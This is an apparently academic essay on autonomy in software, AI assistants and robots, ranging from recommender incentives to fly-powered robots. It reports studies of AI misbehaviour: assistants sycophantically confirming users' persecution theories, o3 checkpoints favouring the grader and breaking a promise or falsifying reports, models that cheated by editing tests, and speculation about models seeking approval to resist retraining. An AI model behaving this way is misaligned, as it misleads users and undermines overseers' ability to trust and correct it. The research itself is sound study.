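"Poor judgement" is the more worrying of Friedman's two grounds, since a designer could say it of anyone who wants something the designer wouldn't choose. Laitinen and Sahlgren partly guard against this by holding that only weightier duties can override the duty to respect a person's autonomy. They also distinguish serious interferences from trivial ones, using an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Restricting someone's religion is a serious violation of autonomy, while making them stop at a red light hardly counts as one.

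### Software with aims of its own

Friedman's four features mostly describe software that serves its user badly. A lot of software also serves a company that earns money when the user clicks, buys or keeps watching. Let *a* be something the software could show, *u* something the user might do in response, and *V(u)* what that response is worth to the company. The software chooses the *a* with the highest

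$$\sum_u P(u \mid a)\,V(u)$$

The user's own benefit appears nowhere in this sum. It matters only if it changes what the user does.

Suppose a video app can recommend either a documentary or a celebrity quarrel. The user has a 0.3 probability of clicking on the documentary and would get 5 points of benefit from it. They have a 0.5 probability of clicking on the quarrel but would get only 1 point. Each click earns the company 1 point. On average, the documentary is worth 0.3 to the company and 1.5 to the user, while the quarrel is worth 0.5 to each. An app that maximizes the company's return therefore recommends the quarrel, even if nobody intends any harm. More click data won't correct the choice, because it doesn't show whether users were glad they clicked.

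Software like this can influence people in four ways, which differ in what they change.

| Method | What it changes | In the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The options the user has | The user can't skip an advertisement |
| Deception | What the user believes about the options | A title promises something the video doesn't contain |
| Trading | What both sides gain | The app finds a film the user enjoys, and the company earns a fee |
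| Nudging | How the options appear | The next episode starts unless the user stops it |

Trading is usually good for the user, who would otherwise have to search a huge catalogue. Coercion and deception are easy to object to, although a short compulsory advertisement is only mild coercion. Nudging is harder to judge because it leaves every option open and misrepresents nothing. It relies on habits and mental shortcuts, such as the tendency to stay with the default.

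To judge a nudge, we need to know what autonomy requires. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes two widely accepted conditions. Competence means having abilities such as planning and self-control. Authenticity means that a person's motives and values are really their own. Having many options guarantees neither. For example, a viewer who meant to watch one episode but watched five could have stopped at any point. The app did them no wrong if they're happy about it the next day, but if they wish they had gone to bed, it helped them act on a desire they don't endorse instead of one they do.

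A bedtime reminder is also a nudge, but a person may set it because they know they will want to watch another episode. Nudges can therefore strengthen or weaken someone's autonomy, depending on which of their goals they serve.

Asking whether people endorse their motives works less well over long periods. Months of recommendations may change what a viewer believes and enjoys, so if they then say they're happy with the evenings they spend watching, the app may have partly produced that satisfaction. But outside influences shape everyone's tastes, and it would be absurd to call all tastes inauthentic. No simple test separates ordinary influence from influence that takes over a person's judgement, so it is very difficult to measure how software affects autonomy.

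### Measuring disempowerment in AI conversations

AI assistants make the problem more personal, because people ask them what to believe and how to behave. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025, and about 60% of them were with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

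The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentic, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

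A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. In their comparison, a doctor has this potential with every patient, because the doctor controls prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Whether this leads to harm depends on how the doctor uses that position.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where the potential was at least moderate, the stronger model also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

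| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 of them. Dividing one column by the other doesn't give the chance that potential turns into harm, because the second column includes cases of moderate potential and the first doesn't.

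The rates also varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use.

When users' beliefs were at risk, the assistant more often agreed too readily than made things up. In some of the worst conversations, it confirmed users' elaborate theories that people were persecuting them. When users' actions were at risk, it often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged. Some later regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me".

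Users rarely objected at the time. In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential were rated positively more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values. This is probably because people who regret a message know something went wrong, while people who have come to believe something false usually don't. Training an assistant mainly to please its users could therefore make the problem worse.

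Sharma and colleagues tested part of this concern on 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each prompt and picked the best with a preference model, which scores answers during training. This model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing by its scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers. That is better than the user ratings would suggest, but such training may do little to reduce the problem.

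In the rated sample, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the overall increase was gradual. Different people may also have been leaving ratings, or raters may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any one cause.

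The rates are rough for other reasons too. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a weak test on a four-level scale, where a program that always answered "mild" would fail only on conversations the human rated "severe". The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision and never told Claude. They think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound. The study covers one company's assistant in one week, so other assistants and later models may do better or worse.

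An observational study also can't show what the same people would have believed or done without the assistant. Sharma and colleagues cite research by Cheng and others (2025) that comes closer to showing an effect. It found that flattering AI models make people less willing to repair conflicts with others. Two randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and others and by Luettgau and others, found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained use of AI. But well-being differs from autonomy, since people can make themselves miserable through decisions that are entirely their own.

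### Choosing to hand over a choice

Asking an assistant to write a difficult message is a decision, just as hiring a lawyer is. If autonomy means acting on one's own decisions, this decision does not seem to reduce it.

Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't disempowering in itself, and that someone who relies on GPS has lost nothing important by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Buijsman and colleagues make a similar point about programmers who can no longer write code unaided but produce better software with AI. Giving up autonomy in one task often gives people more autonomy in pursuing their larger goals. How much people delegate is therefore a poor measure of how much autonomy they have lost, and in some conversations with potential to distort users' actions, people may be getting exactly the help they want.

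The objection assumes, however, that the person really chose to hand over the decision. In *Spyware vs. Spyware*, Grimmelmann shows that clicking "I agree" can be weak evidence of such a choice. In 2019 researchers found that the video-calling program Zoom had installed a hidden web server on Mac computers so that users could join calls with one click. A malicious web page could use the server to put visitors into a video call without asking them. Apple deleted it from millions of computers in an update that most users never noticed. Apple's licence agreement, which runs to over 9,000 words, allowed automatic updates, but if accepting it counted as consent to deleting the server, it would also have counted as consent to deleting Zoom altogether.

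Grimmelmann's better defence of Apple is that most users would have wanted the update if they had understood the risk. Users could also turn off silent updates, and anyone who wanted a web server could still run one. On this view, consent is a question of fact, and the more unusual or dangerous an action is, the more specific the consent must be. Apple's software acted without asking, but it probably still served its users' autonomy. However, the argument depends on Apple having correctly judged what users wanted, and a company with something to gain could easily misjudge that.

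Even a well-informed choice to delegate can go wrong if the person can't tell when the machine is failing. Radiologists can recognize a spoiled scan, but Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems usually show no such clear signs of failure. People then rely on them too much or too little, and may also lose the skill they would need to notice a mistake. In one study they cite, financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers and about how to work unaided as they relied more on AI. In another, students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool, but their comments became shorter and more generic once the researchers took it away. That study didn't follow the students for long, so it shows dependence on the tool but not a lasting loss of skill.

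These findings matter for the objection because a decision to delegate is easier to defend if the person can reverse it. The programmer can check whether the software runs, and may never need to write it unaided. Someone who asks an assistant to word an apology can still read it and decide that it sounds wrong. Asking whether one owes an apology at all is riskier, and letting the assistant settle every such question is riskier still. Adults sometimes choose to defer to an authority on how to live, and Sharma and colleagues don't treat this as a disorder. But a person who trusts only the assistant's moral judgement has no independent way to notice when it is bad, and so has little reason to reverse the decision to delegate.

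## Goal, motivational and belief autonomy: who sets the aims

People usually set a machine's goals, and the machine finds ways to reach them. Goal autonomy, also called motivational autonomy, is the ability to set, adopt or refuse goals. It is easy to confuse with skill at pursuing goals that someone else has set, so the table lists both.

| What the machine can do | Example | Vacuum cleaner that can do it |
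|---|---|---|
| Choose means to a given goal | Turn left or right at a table leg | The push-button cleaner |
| Generate subgoals | Recharge before starting on the bedroom | The self-starting cleaner |
| Adopt or refuse another's goal | Take one neighbour's job and turn down another's | A cleaner that hires itself out to pay for its electricity |
| Produce final goals | Start to pursue something that isn't a step toward any goal it already had | Probably none of them |

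The manual cleaner can't do any of this, because the person pushing it makes all the decisions. The push-button and self-starting cleaners have at most subservient autonomy, since even the self-starting one only works out what its owner's goal requires.

The cleaner that hires itself out is harder to classify. Suppose its owner told it to keep the house clean but stopped paying for power, so it works for the neighbours to buy electricity. If it buys electricity so that it can clean the house, its final goal is still the owner's. But it may clean only to stay charged. The owner could test this by covering the floors for a year so that they never got dirty, and seeing whether the cleaner still looked for work. If it did, staying charged would probably be its final goal. Even then, the cleaner may not have produced that goal itself, because its designers may have written it in.

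### Is goal autonomy all or nothing?

Luck and d'Inverno call an agent autonomous only if it generates goals from its own motivations. In *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, written with Steve Munroe, they argue that this ability is absolute, so an agent either has it or doesn't. They accept that independence from others comes in degrees and is useful to measure, but they distinguish it from autonomy. For example, someone who can't finish a paper without a co-author depends on that person, but may still have come up with the idea of writing it.

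Motivations, such as greed, are desires or preferences that the agent doesn't derive from anything more basic. Greed may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank, but it doesn't itself describe a state of affairs to bring about. Luck and colleagues write a motivation as a triple ⟨*m*, *v*, *b*⟩, where *m* is the kind of motivation, *v* is its current strength, and *b* indicates whether that strength is fixed. In one simple design, the strongest motivation controls the agent.

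Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a tidiness motivation that grows as dust builds up and a hunger motivation that grows as its battery runs down. If tidiness is at 0.4 and hunger at 0.7, the cleaner searches its store of known goals for one that reduces hunger, and heads for the charger. Once charging has lowered hunger to 0.1, tidiness is the stronger motivation, so the cleaner forms the goal of cleaning the hall.

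This cleaner is autonomous by Luck and colleagues' definition, which seems too easy to meet. A programmer could make the self-starting cleaner autonomous by replacing its goal "keep the floors clean" with a variable called "tidiness", without changing anything it does. Luck and colleagues seem willing to accept such cases, since they would call a robot that rivets panels onto aircraft autonomous if it had motivations such as hunger and achievement.

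The absolute view also has trouble with one of Luck and colleagues' own examples, in which a man incapacitates his colleague and uses the unconscious victim as a hat stand. The victim still has motivations, so he counts as an autonomous agent although he controls nothing. Luck and colleagues describe him as an autonomous agent in an obligatory relationship. It is simpler to say, as the relational view does, that the victim has temporarily lost his autonomy from his colleague.

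They also leave out the possibility that goal generation comes in degrees. The cleaner that hires itself out, for example, might choose its customers but not the kind of work it does, and most people are in a similar position at work.

The relational view is compatible with the idea that goals matter most. In the conference talk *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) keeps the relational definition but describes having goals of one's own as the deepest form of autonomy. This preserves the appeal of Luck and d'Inverno's position without their claim that autonomy is all or nothing.

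### Adopting someone else's goal

An agent with its own goals can still work for others. In the 1995 paper that defined autonomy as a relation, Castelfranchi asked what would let an agent take on other agents' goals without losing control of its own. He proposed a "double filter" against influence. Other agents can change the agent's goals only through its beliefs, and the agent controls what it believes. Once it believes that another agent wants something, it adopts that goal only for reasons of its own.

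Suppose a neighbour tells the cleaner in a message that her hall is filthy and that she will pay three euros. The cleaner first considers whether the message is relevant and credible. If she didn't pay last time, it may not believe the offer. If it believes her, it still has to decide whether three euros is worth the electricity.

Promises and threats can change an agent's goals but not its beliefs, a principle Castelfranchi calls Pascal's law. The neighbour could pay the cleaner to skip a dirty room or to report that it is clean, but not to believe that it is clean, because payment isn't evidence of the room's condition.

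Castelfranchi calls this goal adoption "self-interested" in his abstract, but in a later talk he insists that autonomous doesn't mean selfish. In the talk, an agent adopts another's goal if it acquires the goal because it believes the other has it, and keeps it only while it believes this. If the neighbour cancels her party and no longer cares about the hall, a cleaner that had adopted her goal will drop it, while one that wanted the hall clean anyway will carry on.

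An agent can adopt another's goal for altruistic, instrumental or cooperative reasons. The cleaner might clean the hall for the neighbour's sake (altruistic), for money, as Adam Smith's baker makes bread for customers (instrumental), or because its owner shares the hall with the neighbour and both need it clean (cooperative).

If any motive counts, however, the condition rules out very little. A cleaner designed with an overriding wish to please its owner would satisfy the condition while obeying every order, because it would have its own reason to obey. Castelfranchi distinguishes goals that an agent adopts from goals that others write into it without giving it a real choice. The cleaner adopts each order, but only because of a wish that its designers wrote in, so whether it has goal autonomy depends on whether that wish can count as its own.

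### Deciding what to believe

If other agents can change an agent's goals only through its beliefs, the agent also needs some control over where its beliefs come from. Barber and Park (2004), in *Agent belief autonomy in open multi-agent systems*, define an agent's degree of belief autonomy by how much it depends on others to form its beliefs about the world. They propose that an agent choose its sources by trustworthiness, coverage and cost, where cost reflects how promptly the information arrives.

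A cleaning robot that should run only when nobody is resting could use its own microphone, the owner's calendar or the house's motion sensors. The microphone gives immediate readings but covers only one floor. The calendar covers the whole week, but the owner often forgets to update it. The motion sensors are accurate but may take several minutes to report. Because no source is best for every purpose, Barber and Park relate belief autonomy to particular goals. No agent can be fully independent, since it knows only a limited number of sources and depends on other agents to learn of more.

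Greater independence can make an agent's beliefs worse. A cleaner that trusted only its microphone would have a lot of belief autonomy, but it might start up next to a sleeping baby. To protect its goals, the cleaner mainly needs to be able to choose its sources and drop any that prove unreliable, which it can do while still relying on the calendar for most of what it knows.

### Learning as the test

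Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, use a criterion that doesn't mention goals. According to *The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use* (Sartor and Omicini, 2016), they count an agent as autonomous if it learns what it can to make up for partial or incorrect prior knowledge. Suppose a robot cleaner's factory-installed map wrongly shows carpet in a study that has floorboards. By this criterion, a cleaner that discovers the mistake and changes its brush setting is more autonomous than one that keeps following the map, even if neither can refuse a job.

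The criterion concerns independence from the designers' knowledge. Luck and d'Inverno's short statement *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory* cites a similar idea from the roboticist Luc Steels, who holds that an autonomous system must form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. By that standard most robots are only automatic, because they remain under their designers' control.

An agent can learn without having goal autonomy. The cleaner in the study learns better means to a goal that never changes. But learning can also change goals. Castelfranchi's talk includes it among the sources of final goals, for example when a means becomes an end. People who took up running to lose weight sometimes keep running for its own sake.

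Because so many criteria are in use, people can disagree about whether a machine is autonomous even when they agree about what it does. Haselager argues in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* that roboticists have come to call a system autonomous if it performs tasks independently, whereas philosophers require that it choose its own goals. The two groups can therefore give opposite answers about the same cleaning robot and both be right by their own definitions. Haselager thinks they could instead debate what makes a system's goals genuinely its own.

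### Can a designed goal be the machine's own?

An obvious answer is that a robot's goals aren't its own because its designers put them there. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) make a similar claim in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, where they write that the goals of a robot that can't constitute itself are extrinsic to it.

However, if a goal can't be one's own because somebody else instilled it, hardly any adult has goals of their own either. Nobody chooses their genes, and parents deliberately give their children goals, such as being honest or doing well at school.

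Engineers sometimes specify very little, which weakens the reply that parents leave far more open than engineers do. In Craig Reynolds's simulation of flocking birds, each bird follows three simple rules about its distance from its neighbours and its speed. The flock can steer around obstacles and stay together, though no rule describes the flock. It is also unclear why the amount of detail should matter. A daughter whose parents planned her medical career down to the choice of university might still be wholeheartedly committed to medicine.

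A better reply is that children can grow up to question what their parents taught them. In the handbook chapter *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler takes three aspects of autonomy from Margaret Boden: how far experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct an agent's behaviour, how far the agent generated those mechanisms itself, and how far it can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent must be able to form its own plan of life and revise it in light of evidence.

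This does distinguish adults from vacuum cleaners, but by what they can do with a goal rather than by who gave it to them. Someone who gives up their parents' religion does so because of other values, such as truthfulness, which they probably also learned from somebody. If people count as autonomous on that basis, so would a machine that could revise its designers' goals in the same way.

Haselager argues that a system's goals belong to it through its body and its ongoing attempt to keep that body stable. A hungry animal searches for food as part of this attempt, whereas a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery just stops, and someone can recharge it a year later. This account explains well why hunger is the animal's own, but it is less convincing for a mathematician's wish to prove a theorem or for the goal of a hunger striker, who harms the body to pursue it.

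The body, too, matters because of how a system works, not who made it. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that a designer could set up the conditions in which an autonomous system forms itself.

One might still object that designers give machines goals for the designers' benefit, while parents mostly act for the child's. Parents who raised a son purely to work in the family shop would wrong him. But he might sincerely love shopkeeping, so their motive is a reason to blame them more than a reason to deny that the goal is his.

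Where a goal comes from therefore doesn't determine whether it is the machine's own. The cleaner with the built-in wish to please falls short because it can't examine that wish or give it up.

### Building a machine that sets its own goals

Di Paolo and Iizuka built two simulated agents to show how easily models of goal-setting can go wrong. The first agent moved left and right beneath falling shapes. When an outside signal was 0, it caught circles and avoided diamonds, and when the signal was 1, it did the opposite. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time over a fairly wide range of sizes. They then replaced the outside signal with a small oscillating circuit inside the agent, whose output depended on its own rhythm and on what the agent saw. The agent then sometimes caught circles and sometimes avoided them, which an observer might call capricious.

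Di Paolo and Iizuka attached a circuit to a finished agent, which was then in a sense giving itself instructions. They don't consider this autonomy, because the circuit could just as well have operated the agent by remote control from another room. They conclude that autonomy depends on how a whole system is organised, so adding a goal-setting module can't make a system autonomous. This is a fair criticism of their circuit, but the remote-control test proves less than they suggest. If part of a person's brain were in another room and communicated by radio, the person's decisions would still be their own.

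The second agent could approach either of two lights, A and B. Its simulated neurons had two ranges of activity in which their connections stayed fixed, one for each light. Whenever a neuron's activity left these ranges, its connections changed until it was stable again. Over 100 trials with the lights in random positions, the agent approached B about 25 times in a row, then A about 35 times, and then switched again. While it was committed to one light, it ignored the other even if that one was directly ahead. At other times its choice depended on where the lights were. No component of the agent stored the preference. Di Paolo and Iizuka think this comes closer to autonomy but still falls short, partly because they had chosen the two ranges themselves.

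They call the builder's difficulty "the apparent paradox of artificial autonomy". The system should in some sense build itself, but more sophisticated behaviour may need more design. They describe an experiment in which Tuci, Quinn and Harvey tried to use simulated evolution to produce a robot that learned to find a hidden target by using a light as a landmark. When the researchers rewarded only finding the target, the robots always went the same way and succeeded half the time. Robots that could learn what the light meant evolved only when the researchers first rewarded approaching the light and later withdrew that reward.

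If someone did build a machine that set its own goals, it would be unclear what use it was to anyone else. A cleaning robot whose preferences drifted like the second agent's might clean for a month and then switch to another activity.

One solution is to trade with the agent. The cleaner that hires itself out is useful to its neighbours without sharing their goals, but only until someone offers it a better deal. Another solution is to find work in which both sides need the same result, though such work may be scarce.

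Luck and colleagues hold that nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside. They suggest that its designers give it motivations that guide what it does, so that control is "on-board". They also question whether the strong kind of autonomy is worth having in many applications, and warn that it could be very dangerous in a tank or a missile. A floor-cleaning robot normally needs only to choose means and generate subgoals.

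Designing a machine's motivations works only if it ends up with the ones its designers intended. Designers can at least read the motivations in the program if they wrote them by hand, but if they trained the machine by rewarding its behaviour, they have to infer its motivations from what it does.

### Does a trained model serve its grader or its users?

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from an automated grader. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to help users behaves the same as one that aims for a high score from the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguished these aims by changing what models believed.

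They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. The first copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one harmless coding style, such as double quotation marks, and that users preferred the alternative. The second copy's documents had the preferences the other way round. None of them showed an AI acting on these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses style *f*, the measure is

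$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users want } f)$$

where logit *R* is the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*), and whichever party isn't named wants the alternative. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Giving the two parties opposite preferences matters because a helpful model that knew only the grader's preference might reasonably guess that users shared it.

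Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been much easier, but models can recognise that as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, recognised the test and wrote the code in the users' style. In Castelfranchi's terms, a claim in a prompt has to pass the model's filter on beliefs, while training on documents bypasses that filter.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader more strongly, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the conflict was between two of these other parties, how strongly the models favored one over the other changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise, but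 results were mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

They also used the promise task to test something more serious than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep its word or use the tool to finish the job. In the documents this time, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether honesty or finishing the task mattered more.

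| What the documents implied | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, the odds of it breaking the promise were about twice as high for the early version and almost 70 times as high for the late version. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify a report.

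The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% isn't evidence that they taught it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. In that condition it also believed that its developers wanted the task finished, so it wasn't being honest to please them.

Two other models came from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, which had rewarded them for passing software tests until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one comparison between grader and users, this training raised the gap in the grader's favour from 29 to 83 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 0 to 7 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, which suggests that the models, or at least gpt-oss-120b, had learned something broader than this one way to cheat.

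The method is less reliable for judging how much a single model cares about its users. Højmark and colleagues checked it on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and leadership respectively. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four evaluations the user-pleasing model seemed to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original model already leaned toward the grader. Still, a small gap in the grader's favour is poor evidence that a model neglects its users. The change over o3's training is better evidence, since any bias in the documents was the same at every stage.

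However, that change comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The researchers also didn't check broadly whether training on the documents had altered the models in other ways. The results don't show how o3 behaved after safety training, and an influence the researchers left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have been stronger than the grader's.

The late version behaved as though it had adopted the grader's goals in Castelfranchi's sense, because it dropped them when it believed the grader wanted something else. This is weak evidence of goal autonomy. The model acted more independently of its developers' wishes but depended more on the grader's, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it chose for itself the aim of satisfying the grader. On Luck and d'Inverno's definition, however, the model could be autonomous even if it did whatever the grader wanted,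 because a desire for the grader's approval could be a motivation.

Designers who hope to instil the right motivations can't tell from good behaviour in training which motivations a model has. Adding more varied tasks may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those too.

The experiment also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means, for example to prevent further training from changing its other goals. Researchers might be able to tell these apart with documents implying that grades could no longer affect the model. A model that sought approval for its own sake would presumably keep seeking it, while one that sought it only to protect its other goals would have no reason to continue.

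## Energy, biological and causal autonomy: self-maintenance and its measurement

An animal dies if it doesn't find food, which is why Haselager regards its hunger as its own and not as something a designer gave it. Roboticists have tried to build one part of such a self-sustaining body, the energy supply. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) defines energetic autonomy as an agent's ability to keep itself viable for long periods, without running so short of any vital resource that it can't recover. The robot must get energy from its surroundings, and its tasks must take more energy in total than it had at the start. NASA's Mars rover Spirit met this definition with its solar panels, but a robot relying only on a huge battery wouldn't, however long the battery lasted.

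Solar panels are no use in a sewer or deep under water, so Melhuish's group in Bristol built robots that run on food.

### A robot that runs on dead flies

EcoBot-II is a foam disc 27 cm across with two motors and eight microbial fuel cells, and it weighs 780 grams. Each cell contains bacteria from sewage sludge and one dead fly. As the bacteria digest the fly, they release energy, some of it carried by electrons that flow from an electrode through the robot's circuits. Hydrogen ions pass through a membrane to a second electrode that is open to the air. There they combine with the electrons and oxygen to form water.

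A cell produces only about 20 microwatts, so the robot can't run its motors continuously. It stores charge in capacitors and uses it in bursts of two or three seconds. In each burst it moves about 2 cm toward a light, measures the temperature and sends the reading by radio. Then it waits for the capacitors to recharge. In short trials, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues recorded a burst about every 14 minutes, and the robot took six hours to travel 50 cm (*Artificial symbiosis*).

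On longer runs, eight flies powered the robot for 11 days on average, and it covered about 2 metres. The flies contained 701 joules of energy, of which the robot used 9.5, or 1.35%. An AA battery holds 4.2 watt-hours, according to the University of the West of England's *Energy Autonomy*, which is about 1,600 times what the robot used. The abstract by Melhuish and colleagues gives the 14-minute interval between moves for the long runs too, but they counted 150 moves in 264 hours, or one every hour and three quarters.

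Ieropoulos and colleagues fairly describe the robot's energetic autonomy as partial, since people put the flies in and, for about the first five days, moistened the electrodes by hand. A later model, EcoBot-III, did more for itself. It collected food and water, digested the food and got rid of the waste (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010, *EcoBot-III*). The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* adds that it had 48 fuel cells and moved along a steel track between supplies of wastewater and tap water. It ran for seven days in a closed, temperature-controlled arena, doing nothing but gathering food to power more gathering, until a pump broke.

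A robot that has to find its own food has less time for its owner's tasks. Melhuish and colleagues expect such robots to interrupt a mission to collect a fallen apple, or to skip a small task now to save energy for a bigger one later. A vacuum cleaner that worked this way might leave the hall half cleaned to search the kitchen for crumbs to use as fuel.

EcoBot-III also couldn't mend its pump. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University published a partial solution, which they call robot metabolism. Their robots are made of bars that lengthen, shorten and join at magnetic ends, so a robot can shed a broken bar and take in another from its surroundings. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and went downhill about two thirds faster. But the bars were ready-made, with motors inside, and the robots couldn't make new ones.

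### Systems that produce themselves

Living things make their own components, and the biologist Francisco Varela held that their autonomy consists in doing so. In the 1970s Varela and Humberto Maturana introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production. *Autonomy: A Review and a Reappraisal* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) quotes a later definition, in which an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and those components continuously regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit. In a bacterium, for example, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting away. The cell keeps replacing both as they wear out.

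In 1979 Varela extended the idea to systems that don't physically manufacture anything. An autonomous system in this broader sense is a network of processes that depend on one another for their existence and together form a recognisable unit. This is constitutive autonomy, and biological autonomy usually means the same property in living things. Varela (1997) adds that the unit's identity is the point of reference for its interactions with its surroundings. Sugar, for instance, becomes food only when there is a bacterium that can live on it.

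Three other names on Vernon's list belong to this tradition. Basic autonomy, a term from Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, is self-production in its minimal form, as in a single cell that manages its own matter and energy. Adaptive autonomy adds behaviour. Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, defines it as a system's keeping its essential variables within the limits of survival by adjusting its interaction with the environment, through processes partly separate from metabolism. A rat shows basic autonomy when it burns sugar to rebuild its cells, and adaptive autonomy when its blood sugar falls and its nervous system sends it looking for food. The separation is useful because nerves can change what the rat does in a fraction of a second, without rebuilding its body.

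The meaning of mental autonomy is less settled, since Vernon credits the term to Tom Ziemke and Robert Lowe but doesn't define it. He describes an architecture they published with Anthony Morse, in which levels of self-maintenance run from metabolism through reflexes and learning to the internal simulation of behaviour before acting. Mental autonomy fits best at the top level, where a rat might compare two routes to food before setting off. In animals each level depends on the ones below it, but engineers often build the top level without the bottom one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that plans its route does nothing to maintain its own parts.

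### What a system does and how it is organised

Froese and colleagues sort the many uses of "autonomy" in artificial life into two groups. Behavioural autonomy concerns what a system does, particularly whether it can interact with its environment in a stable or flexible way, regardless of who built the system. Constitutive autonomy concerns whether the system's own processes produce and maintain it.

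| | Behavioural autonomy | Constitutive autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Considerable: it finds its way around furniture and back to its charger | None: a factory made its parts, and it can't replace them |
| Bacterium | Some: it swims toward food and away from poison | Yes: it makes its own enzymes and membrane |
| Candle flame | Very little: it recovers from a slight draught but can't look for wax | Disputed |

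The candle flame is hard to classify. Its heat melts the wax, turns it into vapour and draws in fresh air, and the burning vapour produces more heat. These processes depend on one another and form a recognisable unit, so the flame seems to meet Varela's broader definition of autonomy. It is arguably not autopoietic, because it builds nothing like a membrane between itself and the air.

Varela thought that a system is either autopoietic or not. The philosopher Mark Bickhard treats autonomy as a matter of degree, according to how a system contributes to its own persistence. The flame contributes a little, but always in the same way, whatever the conditions. A bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it is rising and tumbles off in a new direction when it isn't. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the system changes how it maintains itself as conditions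 change. His view handles the flame better, since it explains both why the flame resembles a living thing and why the resemblance is slight.

Froese and colleagues want to keep both kinds of autonomy because neither works as a general definition. The behavioural definition covers almost all robots, while the constitutive one covers hardly any. In 2007 they judged that artificial agents had become more autonomous in their behaviour since the early 1990s, but that most research had not addressed constitutive autonomy. Better navigation, for example, would increase the behavioural autonomy of the vacuum cleaner in the table but not its constitutive autonomy.

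EcoBot-III doesn't fit any single row of the table, because the bacteria inside it are constitutively autonomous but the pumps and motors around them aren't. *Energy and metabolism*, a 2018 book chapter on these robots, points out that each side depends on the other. The bacteria supply the electricity that runs the machine, and the machine feeds them and removes their waste. This loop maintains itself at least as well as a candle flame does, although nothing in it can make a new pump.

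### Is anything at stake for a machine?

Many researchers in Varela's tradition think that a system needs constitutive autonomy to have goals of its own. Their argument has three premises:

1. A goal is a system's own only if success or failure matters to that system.
2. Success or failure can matter to a system only if its existence depends on what it does.
3. The existence of present-day robots doesn't depend on what they do.

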